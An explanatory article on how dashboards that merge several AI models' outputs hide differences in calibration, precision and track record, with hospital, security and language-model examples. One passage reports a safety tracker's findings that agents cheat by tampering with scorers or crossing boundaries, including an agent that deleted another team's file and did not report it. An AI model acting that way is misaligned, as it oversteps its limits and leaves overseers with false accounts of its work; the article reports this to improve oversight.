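# How aggregated dashboards hide differences in reliability between AI models

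## What an aggregated dashboard is and how the models behind it can differ

An aggregated dashboard is a display that merges the outputs of several AI models into fewer signals than there are models. A merged signal may be a percentage, a count, a colour or a place in a queue. The overseer is the person who watches the display and decides whether to act on a signal, check it or ignore it. Hospitals, security teams and compliance departments use such displays because their models make more judgements than anyone could read one at a time. The models are seldom equally good, and the overseer often cannot use the merged signal to tell them apart.

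For example, Microsoft sells a login-protection service, Entra ID Protection, to organisations that want to know when someone has stolen an employee's credentials. The service uses more than twenty kinds of detection, but customers need the P2 licence to see which premium detection fired. Without it, every premium detection appears as "Additional risk detected". One of these, password spray, fires only after Microsoft has confirmed that an attacker found the user's correct password. Another, anomalous token, fires when the digital token that keeps a user signed in has an unusual lifetime or is used from an unusual location. Microsoft warns that this detection is more likely than normal to produce false positives at its low and medium risk levels. An administrator who sees only "Additional risk detected" therefore can't tell whether the cause is a near-certain break-in or an employee signing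 in while travelling.

### Who watches, and why they want one signal

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, possibly in aggregated form, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Some overseers correct individual outputs as they arrive, while others track performance over weeks or enforce regulations and contracts. The information they need on a screen depends on the decision they will use it to make.

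A radiologist decides which scan to open first. In January 2026 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared Aidoc software that checks a body CT for eleven findings, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture, and notifies the clinician of any it suspects. The clinician must still read the full images, and the software doesn't move any scan down the ordinary queue. A security analyst decides which incidents to investigate and which to close as false alarms. An identity administrator often decides in advance how to respond to a risky user. Microsoft lets customers set a policy that requires a second proof of identity or a new password once a user's merged risk level reaches low, medium or high. The merged level then triggers the action without anyone having to look at the screen.

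People who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) mostly decide which agent to examine. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* describes a screen of fleet-level health scores, alert summaries and error rates for team managers, administrators, cost managers and security teams. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) presents another product, Agent 365, which combines an inventory of agents with risk signals from three of the company's security products. Risk and compliance officers decide whether a system needs a review, a fix or retraining. For them, *AI monitoring dashboard*, from the data-governance firm RecordPoint, puts totals for all systems at the top of the page and a row for each system below. RecordPoint says the page is for triage and that detailed review belongs elsewhere.

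It is reasonable to want one signal. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, researchers examined 93,319 X-rays from county and township clinics in Yichang, China. Reading only the images that the software flagged would have cut the radiologists' workload by 85.5%. Security teams have another reason to combine signals, because some intrusions look harmless in any single product's log. Microsoft joins alerts across products so that analysts can see the whole sequence in one ordered worklist.

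Merging can also improve the answer, for statistical reasons covered later. *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends running several models on one task and deciding the result by majority, unanimity or an operator's review. It lists development effort, skills and training time as drawbacks, but doesn't mention the information that a reader of the final result can no longer see.

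### Five ways of merging

An averaged score combines the models' scores into one number. *Understanding your Results*, by Ben M, describes how Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, scores a file with several detectors, weights them by reliability and type of content, and gives the customer a percentage with a severity label. For still images, Huang's *Image Detection* lists four detectors that examine faces and four counterparts that examine the whole frame, all contributing to one score. Huang advises customers to use that score for most decisions and reserve the individual results for debugging, audits and deeper investigation.

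For CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), 43 modelling groups supplied 53 forecasts in early December. CDC's combined forecast was for 14,200 to 53,300 US hospital admissions in the week ending December 19.

A vote count gives every model equal weight. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes a service that checks submitted files and links with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. In the sample file report in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of 60 engines flag the file as harmful. Some engines match known signatures and others use heuristics, but each engine that flags the file adds one to the total. The report also has a separate tally of votes from registered users, which are weighted by the voter's reputation.

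A merged alert queue sorts alerts from many sources into one list. In its Defender portal, Microsoft groups related alerts from eleven listed services into incidents and gives each incident a priority from 0 to 100. Red means above 85, orange means 15 to 85, and gray means below 15. The priority depends on severity, the importance of the affected asset, the rarity of the alert type and several other inputs, including one listed only as "SnR". If that stands for signal-to-noise ratio, it is the input most likely to reflect a detector's history of false alarms. A queue can also keep results from different sources separate. For example, the FDA summary of Aidoc's product describes a separate flag and preview image for every suspected finding.

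Dashboard traffic lights often show the worst status among the items they cover. Dataiku's *API Endpoints* describes this rule in a platform for deploying and monitoring models. Each endpoint (an address at which other programs call a model) takes the worst status of any model matched to it. The endpoint's global status is then the worst of three statuses, which cover whether the service is running, how the models are doing, and whether the organisation has approved them. A red light may therefore mean a faulty model, a dead server or a missing approval. The light is also equally red whether one model in ten is failing or all ten are. The advantage of this rule over an average is that healthy models cannot offset a failing one.

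A composite index, often sold as a "trust score", mixes measurements of different kinds. The data-governance company Collibra publishes its formula in Collibra's *AI trust score*. Each factor *i* has a score *s* between 0 and 100 and a weight *w* that the customer can change, and the trust score *T* is their weighted average:

*T* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

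For a model version, the factors are documentation (an owner, a description and a link to a use case), progress through the lifecycle, and whether the catalogue records the model's data and any personal information in them. These are sensible things for a governance team to track, but none of them measures how often the model is right. Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings* nevertheless describes the score's red, orange and green bands as a way to classify "AI model trustworthiness".

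Versions of AI agents have one more factor, the share of monitoring checks the agent passed in the last seven days. Suppose every weight is 1 and an agent scores 100 on the three record-keeping factors but passes only 40% of its checks. Its trust score is (100 + 100 + 100 + 40) / 4 = 85. If monitoring stops for a week, the formula drops that factor and the score rises to 100. Collibra's *AI Command Center Business dashboard* averages the scores of agents, models and use cases together, though a user can filter by type.

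### Three ways in which models differ

Reliability means how far people can depend on a model's outputs for a stated use. It has several parts, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Discrimination is how well a model's scores separate cases with the problem from cases without it. For example, a model that detects fake images might give three fakes scores of 90, 80 and 40, and three genuine images scores of 60, 30 and 10. There are nine ways to pair a fake with a genuine image, and the fake has the higher score in eight of them. That fraction, 0.89, is the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure on which random guessing would average 0.5. Once someone sets a threshold for raising an alert, the model's sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its specificity is the share of problem-free cases it doesn't flag.

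Products from a single vendor can differ considerably in sensitivity and specificity. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, a digest of FDA records, lists a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 98.5% for the diverticulitis detector in Aidoc's eleven-finding product, and 87.8% and 91.6% for the same company's brain-aneurysm triage tool. The conditions and the test scans differ, so these figures don't show which algorithm is better. But both tools met the same 80% goals, so a hospital that knows only that both passed wouldn't know how far apart their results were.

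A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% turn out positive. A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 files at 80% and another 1,000 at 20%, and 400 files in the first group and 20 in the second are fake. The ranking is useful because a file in the first group is twenty times as likely to be fake, but the probabilities are badly off because the actual rates are 40% and 2%. A second detector that scored the same two groups at 40% and 2% would rank the files identically and be perfectly calibrated. On a shared screen, an overseer would have no reason to guess that the first detector's 80% and the second's 40% carry the same information.

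Vendors do not always define clearly what their percentage scores measure. In *How should we interpret results*, Hsieh tells Reality Defender's customers that the score is the likelihood that a file includes generated content. Ben M also applies the company's confidence scale to the amount of generated content. Even if Hsieh is right, the only way to establish whether eight in ten files scored at 80% include generated content is to count how many do.

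Precision, usually called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among all the cases the model sees. Suppose 1% of scans show the condition a tool looks for, so that 10,000 scans contain 100 true cases. At its published rates, Aidoc's diverticulitis detector would correctly flag about 99 scans and wrongly flag about 149, a precision of 40%. The aneurysm tool would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 832, a precision of just under 10%. Even if both tools sent the same kind of notification to the same phone, a diverticulitis alert would be about four times as likely to be correct as an aneurysm alert.

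A low base rate can pull precision down much further. In *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, 273 of the 93,319 X-rays came from patients with the disease, a base rate of 0.3%. The software flagged 13,515 images, and 229 of those were true cases, a precision of 1.7%. If the software kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate at a clinic where one patient in ten has tuberculosis, its precision would rise to about 39%. A model with low precision can still be useful. The software flagged 229 of the 273 cases, while the radiologists working alone found 70.

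### What the merged signal hides

A merged display can hide which model produced the signal, whether the models disagreed, and how good each model's track record is. A designer can fix one of these problems without fixing the others. The table covers the first two for the products above.

| Merged signal | Which model produced it | Whether the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged score: Reality Defender, as Ben M describes it | In a breakdown of scores by model | Only in the breakdown |
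| Vote count: VirusTotal | In a list of engines under the count | In the count itself |
| Alert queue: Microsoft Defender | Through a filter for the source | Hard to see, since a detector that raised no alert adds nothing to the queue |
| Worst-of light: Dataiku | Partly: the separate statuses narrow it down | Not in the light |
| Composite index: Collibra | In the scores of single assets | Does not arise, since the index contains no answers to a shared question |

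Disagreement matters most when several models do the same job. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three algorithms assessed the same 3,902 emergency examinations for bleeding inside the skull. All five found no bleeding in 3,517. At least one suspected bleeding in the remaining 385, and a further review confirmed it in 176 and ruled it out in 209. Both radiologists missed eight of the confirmed bleeds, and at least one algorithm caught each of these. A lone flag can therefore be a bleed that the others missed or a false alarm. A single dashboard light for all three algorithms would look the same in both cases, and also when all three agreed.

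The wording of Reality Defender's scale has this problem. In Ben M's table, the level "Moderate" covers both files in which the system found several signs of AI generation and files on which the models disagree. An investigator would want to handle these differently. When the models disagree, the obvious next step is to ask which detector gave the high score and whether it suits that kind of file.

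A model's track record is the hardest of the three to recover. The breakdown, the engine list and the source filter show an overseer a model's name and current output, which help only someone who already knows how often that model has been right. The CDC's display comes closest of these to supplying that history, because visitors can select individual models and drag the forecast date back to compare old predictions with the admissions that hospitals later reported.

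## Measuring how reliable each model is

An organisation that wants a track record for each model on its dashboard usually has to build one, because a vendor's test results come from other cases and often from other places. The team takes a sample of a model's past outputs, finds someone who can tell which were right, and calculates the model's reliability. It does this the same way for every model so that they can be compared.

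### The use, the outcome and the unit

Before collecting data, the team writes down what the overseer will do with the output, what counts as a correct output, and how long to wait before judging it. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, this means choosing a case definition and a time window. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists the case definition among the strong influences on how well a model appears to perform.

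The unit of counting matters as much. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model that scores a patient repeatedly during a hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated version 2 in two ways. When results were counted by hospital stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they were counted by individual prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and precision was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A manager who wants to know how many flagged patients will develop sepsis needs the figures by stay, while a nurse who has to answer each alert needs them by prediction. If a dashboard shows one model's figure by stay and another's by prediction, the two can't be meaningfully compared.

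### Labelled local cases

The sample should come from the setting where the model will be used. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for their choice, on several datasets. The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. A calibration figure measured on another team's dataset may therefore reflect that dataset more than the model.

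The team can estimate precision from a sample of alerts. To estimate sensitivity, it also needs cases that the model did not flag, and many of them if the problem is rare. In the Yichang tuberculosis study, the software missed 44 cases among about 79,800 X-rays it left unflagged, or one in 1,800. A random sample of 500 unflagged images would probably have contained none of them. It usually takes less work to start from diagnoses that doctors later made by other means and check whether the model had flagged those patients.

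Whoever labels the cases should not see the model's output. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to update a delirium model in which the assessors did not see the model's predictions, because diagnosing delirium is partly a matter of judgement and a prediction could sway the assessor.

### The reliability diagram and two scores

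A reliability diagram compares a model's predicted probabilities with what happened. Each point represents a bin of cases with similar predicted probabilities. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average predicted probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of its cases that turned out positive. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model's probabilities are too high.

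For a language model that answers questions, the stated probability is usually the model's confidence in its answer, and "positive" means the answer was correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such diagrams for language models tested on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran close to the diagonal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a nearly flat curve, so its stated confidence barely indicated whether an answer was right.

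Two numbers summarise the picture. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was correct) and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases *n_b* in each bin *b*:

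ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) × |average *p* in bin *b* − average *y* in bin *b*|

Lower values are better on both measures. The two detectors from the previous section scored 1,000 files containing 400 fakes and another 1,000 containing 20. We can compare them with a third program that gives every file a score of 21%, the overall share of fakes.

| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
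|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.29 | 0.226 | 0.79 |
| 40% and 2% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.79 |
| 21% and 21% | 0 | 0.166 | 0.50 |

The third program has a perfect ECE but can't tell a fake from a genuine file. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about constant confidence. The Brier score partly corrects for this because it penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration, yet it still ranks this program above the 80-and-20 detector. The detector's fault is easier to fix, because a team can recalibrate it by replacing 80% with 40% and 20% with 2%, while relabelling a constant score can't make it informative. Recording the AUC alongside the ECE and Brier score is therefore safest.

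Brier scores also depend on the base rate. A program that always predicts the base rate *r* scores *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 when half of all cases are positive and 0.0099 when one in a hundred is. A fraud model with a Brier score of 0.01 may therefore do worse than always predicting the base rate. A fair comparison measures each model's score against *r*(1 − *r*) for its own cases.

The ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues noted when they used ten bins of equal width. When a problem is rare, nearly all the cases fall into the lowest of these bins, leaving the others almost empty. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) instead put equal numbers of cases in each bin, which makes the curve less noisy. Bins with few cases also inflate the ECE. In a bin of ten cases whose true rate is 50%, the observed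 share will differ from 50% by an average of 12 points by chance. A model with few cases will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than an equally good one with many, so the team should compare models on samples of similar size.

### Precision, its interval and its date

For a model that raises alerts, the most useful single figure is its precision at the threshold now in use. A reviewer takes a random sample of recent alerts and counts the correct ones. If a share *p* of *n* alerts is correct, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. To get a margin of *d*, the reviewer therefore needs

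*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a precision near 45% and a margin of 10 points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.01, or about 95 alerts. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many, about 380. If precision is near 5%, the estimate needs a much tighter margin to be worth reporting, and a margin of 2 points takes about 456 alerts. By the same arithmetic, the team could need more than 900 cases to place each of ten points on a reliability diagram to within 10 percentage points.

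Comparing two models takes more alerts than measuring one. If one model is at 45% and another at 55%, with 95 alerts from each, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the reviewer could not yet say which was better. A difference between 10% and 45% would be clear from far fewer alerts.

The formula assumes independent alerts. Ten alerts about one patient are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so the reviewer should sample one alert per patient or use a method that accounts for the grouping. The formula also fails at the extremes, where it gives a model with no recorded errors a margin of zero. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of language models, switches to the Wilson interval in such cases. By that method, a perfect score on 136 items is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.3%.

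A finished entry might read: "Sepsis alert, version 2, threshold 25, medical wards, January to March 2026: 43 of 95 alerts correct, 45% (35% to 55%)." Without the dates, version and threshold, nobody can tell later whether the figure still applies. A model that raises five alerts a week takes 19 weeks to reach 95, so some models on a dashboard will have wide intervals for a long time.

### Models in hospitals

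Epic's sepsis model shows how much a reliability figure can depend on where and how it is measured. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* studies version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston. It cites earlier research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12% at standard thresholds. In emergency departments, the precision of sepsis alerts from various systems had ranged from 5.8% to 54%.

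Epic then updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 on 227,091 inpatient stays at four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with large differences between institutions. Precision was low, and the model produced many alerts. The paper recommends that hospitals validate the model locally. Version 2's precision of 14.5% per stay is only slightly above the 12% reported for version 1, but the patients and thresholds differ, so the two figures don't measure the effect of the update.

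A model's performance can also drop after a good start. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) reports on two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. One predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. The team measured its performance by the number needed to screen, which is the number of flagged patients per true case, or 1 divided by the precision. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, a precision of about 5%. In February 2021 the number needed to screen jumped to 136, a precision of 0.7%.

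Vanderbilt had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. The model had not got worse, and the number stayed at 22 among the original group. A single figure for the hospital would have hidden that the alerts were about six times as likely to be correct in one group of patients as in all patients together.

Vanderbilt's other model predicts readmission within 30 days. The team tracked the ratio of observed to expected readmissions and found no significant trend for two and a half years, then a possible decline in the final year. Fewer readmissions than the model predicts could mean that the hospital's care had improved or that the model had started to overstate risk, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two. The ratio is also crude, because overestimates in one range of risk can cancel underestimates in another. A reliability diagram would reveal these errors.

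*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested six models, for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, on about 370,000 cases. Discrimination did not change significantly between years for any model, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. A dashboard that tracked only AUC, a measure of discrimination, would have shown six stable models. The shifts did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness at the thresholds the researchers examined, which is more reassuring for a screen that only raises alerts than for one that shows the probability. An automated process fitted each model to its own hospital, so models bought from outside may do worse. The corresponding author works for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company.

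### Language models and agents

AI agents can differ more than any of these hospital models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

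| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The average of the five rates is 25%, but no model's rate is close to that. The average is about thirty times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and half the rate for Grok 4.7. An overseer who checked a quarter of every agent's work would waste effort on three models and check far too little of the other two's work.

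The order of the top models is less certain than the gap in the middle of the ranking. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. With intervals that wide, small differences between the best models may be due to chance, but no plausible error would bring 50.9% down to 8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, so a model's reliability has to be recorded separately for each task.

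A single accuracy figure can also hide how inconsistently a model answers variants of the same question, or the same question asked repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The stricter measure is the probability that a model answers every variant in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers.

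GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. If Claude Opus 5.5's errors were randomly scattered, it would have scored about 23% on the strict measure (0.912 to the power of 16). Its actual score was much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. Running a test once can't separate these two kinds of error, although they need different checks. A second run may expose the inconsistent errors, but a person has to catch the repeatable ones.

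The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these rates would be too pessimistic for most everyday work. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of agents that interpret satellite images, also found a spread between models. It asked twelve models 226 questions, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 13 of the questions, and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna did so on 100.

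A test's treatment of non-answers can also change a model's score. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure by 4.4 points. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace a refusal with a random guess at 25% confidence. Either rule is defensible, but a team has to use the same one for every model.

Stated confidence varies between models even when accuracy doesn't. These are five of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench*:

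| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about the same accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large. Five of the fifteen models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

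Newer models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a decision model, on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors (237 against 346), but it gave a probability of at least 90% for 76% of its errors, compared with 14% for Jev. An overseer who checks only low-confidence answers would miss most of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes. However, Jev's more cautious probabilities did not let the researchers accept more answers at a given level of accuracy, so the difference in confidence came largely from how the two models used the probability scale.

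*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports on six models that tried to identify a young author from written answers, with average confidence ranging from 62% to 88%. Stated confidence predicted which model had produced an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and some models were more confident when wrong than when right. The task is unusual, but a team can easily run the same check on its own data before it puts several models' percentages in one column.

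A model's stated confidence can be least accurate on tasks at the edge of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave them an average probability of 62% and settled 10%. Part of that gap comes from the selection, because the problems a model rates as most promising include the ones it has most overrated. Dashboards that show only high-confidence results have the same selection effect.

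A single model may need several entries because its calibration can vary by type of task. *GLiDE* (2026), in which developers describe their own decision model, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% overall, 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks. The overall figure would understate the model's calibration error in a queue made up of knowledge questions.

### What spoils the record

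Labels often arrive late. If a model predicts death within 30 days, nobody can score this week's predictions until next month, and a team that counts unresolved alerts as false will understate precision. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking a shorter-term outcome, such as survival to five days, as an early warning. This can show that something has changed, but the team should still wait for the actual outcome before recording a result.

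Treatment can change the outcome that a model predicted. Feng and colleagues use the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in the next 30 minutes. If staff give fluids and the pressure holds, the data don't show whether the alert was false or was true and useful. As a result, a more effective model's measured performance will appear to fall faster.

When staff prevent an event that a model predicted, the alert looks like a false alarm, which can reverse a comparison between models on a dashboard. Suppose two models each raise 100 alerts, and 45 of each model's alerts would come true without treatment. Staff act on every alert from model A and prevent 30 of those events, but they ignore model B. The measured precision is then 15% for A and 45% for B, even though the models predicted equally well and only A's alerts helped patients. The problem affects predictions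 more than detections, because a bleed already visible on a scan remains a correct finding whatever the doctors do next.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random subset of patients and observe what happens to them, but this raises an ethical problem. Statistical methods can try to adjust for treatment instead, but they require strong assumptions to hold throughout the monitoring period. Feng and colleagues conclude that no definitive solution exists. At a minimum, the team should log whether anyone acted on each alert and report the two groups separately. Even then, the ignored alerts are not a representative sample, since staff may have had good reasons to ignore them.

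Base rates differ between sites, sometimes enough to change which model's alerts deserve more attention. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, delirium affected 2.22% of cases at the community hospital and 1.15% at the specialist heart and diabetes centre. Sepsis was less common at the community hospital (1.50%) than at the specialist centre (2.13%). If a delirium model and a sepsis model both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals, precision at the community hospital would be 15% for delirium alerts and 11% for sepsis alerts. At the specialist centre, it would be 9% for delirium and 15% for sepsis. Copying the precision labels from one hospital to the other would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

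A model update can make a reliability record invalid without the overseer noticing. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers dropped the older model from their main results. A company that kept sending requests to the old name would have been adding the new model's results to the old model's record. The direction of a model's error can also change between versions. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its own programming work by an average of 20 points, while the later Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10. The researchers asked for the two ratings in different ways, so the change of model may not explain the whole reversal, but a correction fitted to the older version could have made the newer one's ratings less accurate.

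A model's reliability also depends on its settings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to the highest setting increased its strict score from 35.3% to 67.6%. If an administrator lowers the effort to save money, reliability records should treat the result as a different model.

Some changes come without notice. Teams can catch many of these by rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones, allowing for the usual variation between runs. To catch changes in the patients or the workload, Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which plot a measure such as prediction error over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. In their simulation, an alarm came five patients after a large shift, but real shifts may be smaller and real labels may take longer to arrive. Once a team confirms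 a change, it should close the old entry and start a new one. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that some licences forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain proprietary models they have bought, so the team's only other option may be to switch the model off.

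## Combining scores, votes and alerts, and what is lost

A dashboard can appear well calibrated overall even when it combines two badly calibrated models. Suppose models A and B each give a probability of 70% on 1,000 cases, and A is right on 900 of its cases and B on 500. Together they are right on 1,400 of 2,000 cases, or 70%, so the pooled record has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Measured separately, each model has an ECE of 0.20, because A is right 20 percentage points more often than its probabilities imply and B is right 20 points less often.

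The Brier score doesn't reveal the difference between A and B either. The pool scores 0.21, the same as any calibrated forecast of 70%. Relabelling A's answers as 90% and B's as 50% would lower the score to 0.17, but a team would think of this only after splitting the record by model. More data wouldn't help, because two million cases in the same proportions would also be 70% correct.

The error matters when reviewers have to choose what to check. If they have time for half of the answers and pick at random, they will catch about 300 of the 600 mistakes, whereas checking all of B's answers would catch 500. The pooled figure also depends on each model's share of the work. If B's caseload grows to 3,000 while A's stays at 1,000, pooled accuracy falls to 60%, and the dashboard will show a loss of calibration although neither model has changed.

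### Two monitors in one queue

Alerts lose information in a different way. Suppose two monitors watch the same 10,000 cases, 100 of which have the problem. Monitor A catches 80% of the problems and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other cases. Monitor B catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 10%.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Monitor B | 60 | 990 | 6% |
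| Merged queue | 140 | 1,089 | 11% |

The plain average of the two precisions is 25%. The merged queue's precision is much lower because B raises 85% of the alerts. In any merged queue, the model that raises the most alerts has the most influence on overall precision, and that model is often the noisiest.

An overseer who assumes every alert has an 11% chance of being right underrates A's alerts by a factor of four and overrates B's by a factor of two. An overseer with time to check 179 alerts would find 80 problems by checking all of A's, but only about 20 by checking alerts drawn at random from the merged queue.

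### What a vote count leaves out

A display might instead show how many monitors flagged each case. The meaning of "one of two" depends on each monitor's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a signal is when the problem is present than when it is absent. A flag from A has a ratio of 0.80/0.01, or 80, and a flag from B has a ratio of 0.60/0.10, or 6. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.20/0.99, or about 0.20, for A and 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, for B.

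If the monitors' errors are independent given the truth, we can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by these ratios. Independence here means that B is as likely to flag a case that A flagged as one that A didn't, both among cases with the problem and among cases without it.

- Only A flagged: (1/99) × 80 × 0.44 = 0.36, a probability of 26%.
- Only B flagged: (1/99) × 0.20 × 6 = 0.012, a probability of 1.2%.

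| Who flagged the case | With the problem | Without it | Chance of a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| Only A | 32 | 89 | 26% |
| Only B | 12 | 980 | 1.2% |
| Neither | 8 | 8,821 | 0.09% |

A count of "one of two" combines the two middle rows, where 44 of 1,113 cases (4%) are real. That rate is far too low for cases only A flagged and more than three times too high for cases only B flagged.

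The table also shows that adding B's flags to A's raises the number of problems found from 80 to 92 out of 100, but adds 980 false alarms. That is about 82 false alarms for each extra problem found, which may be acceptable for cancer but far too many for expense fraud. A queue that lists only cases flagged by both monitors has a precision of 83% but misses more than half of the problems.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated

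Averaging probabilities takes each model's confidence into account, unlike counting flags, but it does not preserve calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more calibrated forecasts differ, no weighted average of them is calibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

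Suppose half of all files are fake, and two detectors look for different signs of fakery. Each detector gives every file either an 80% or a 20% probability of being fake. Both are calibrated, and their errors are independent. When both give a file 80%, the average is also 80%, but the probability that the file is fake is actually 94%. A score of 80% from either detector has a likelihood ratio of 4, so two of them turn even odds into 16 to 1. The average is too low because it doesn't count the two scores as separate evidence.

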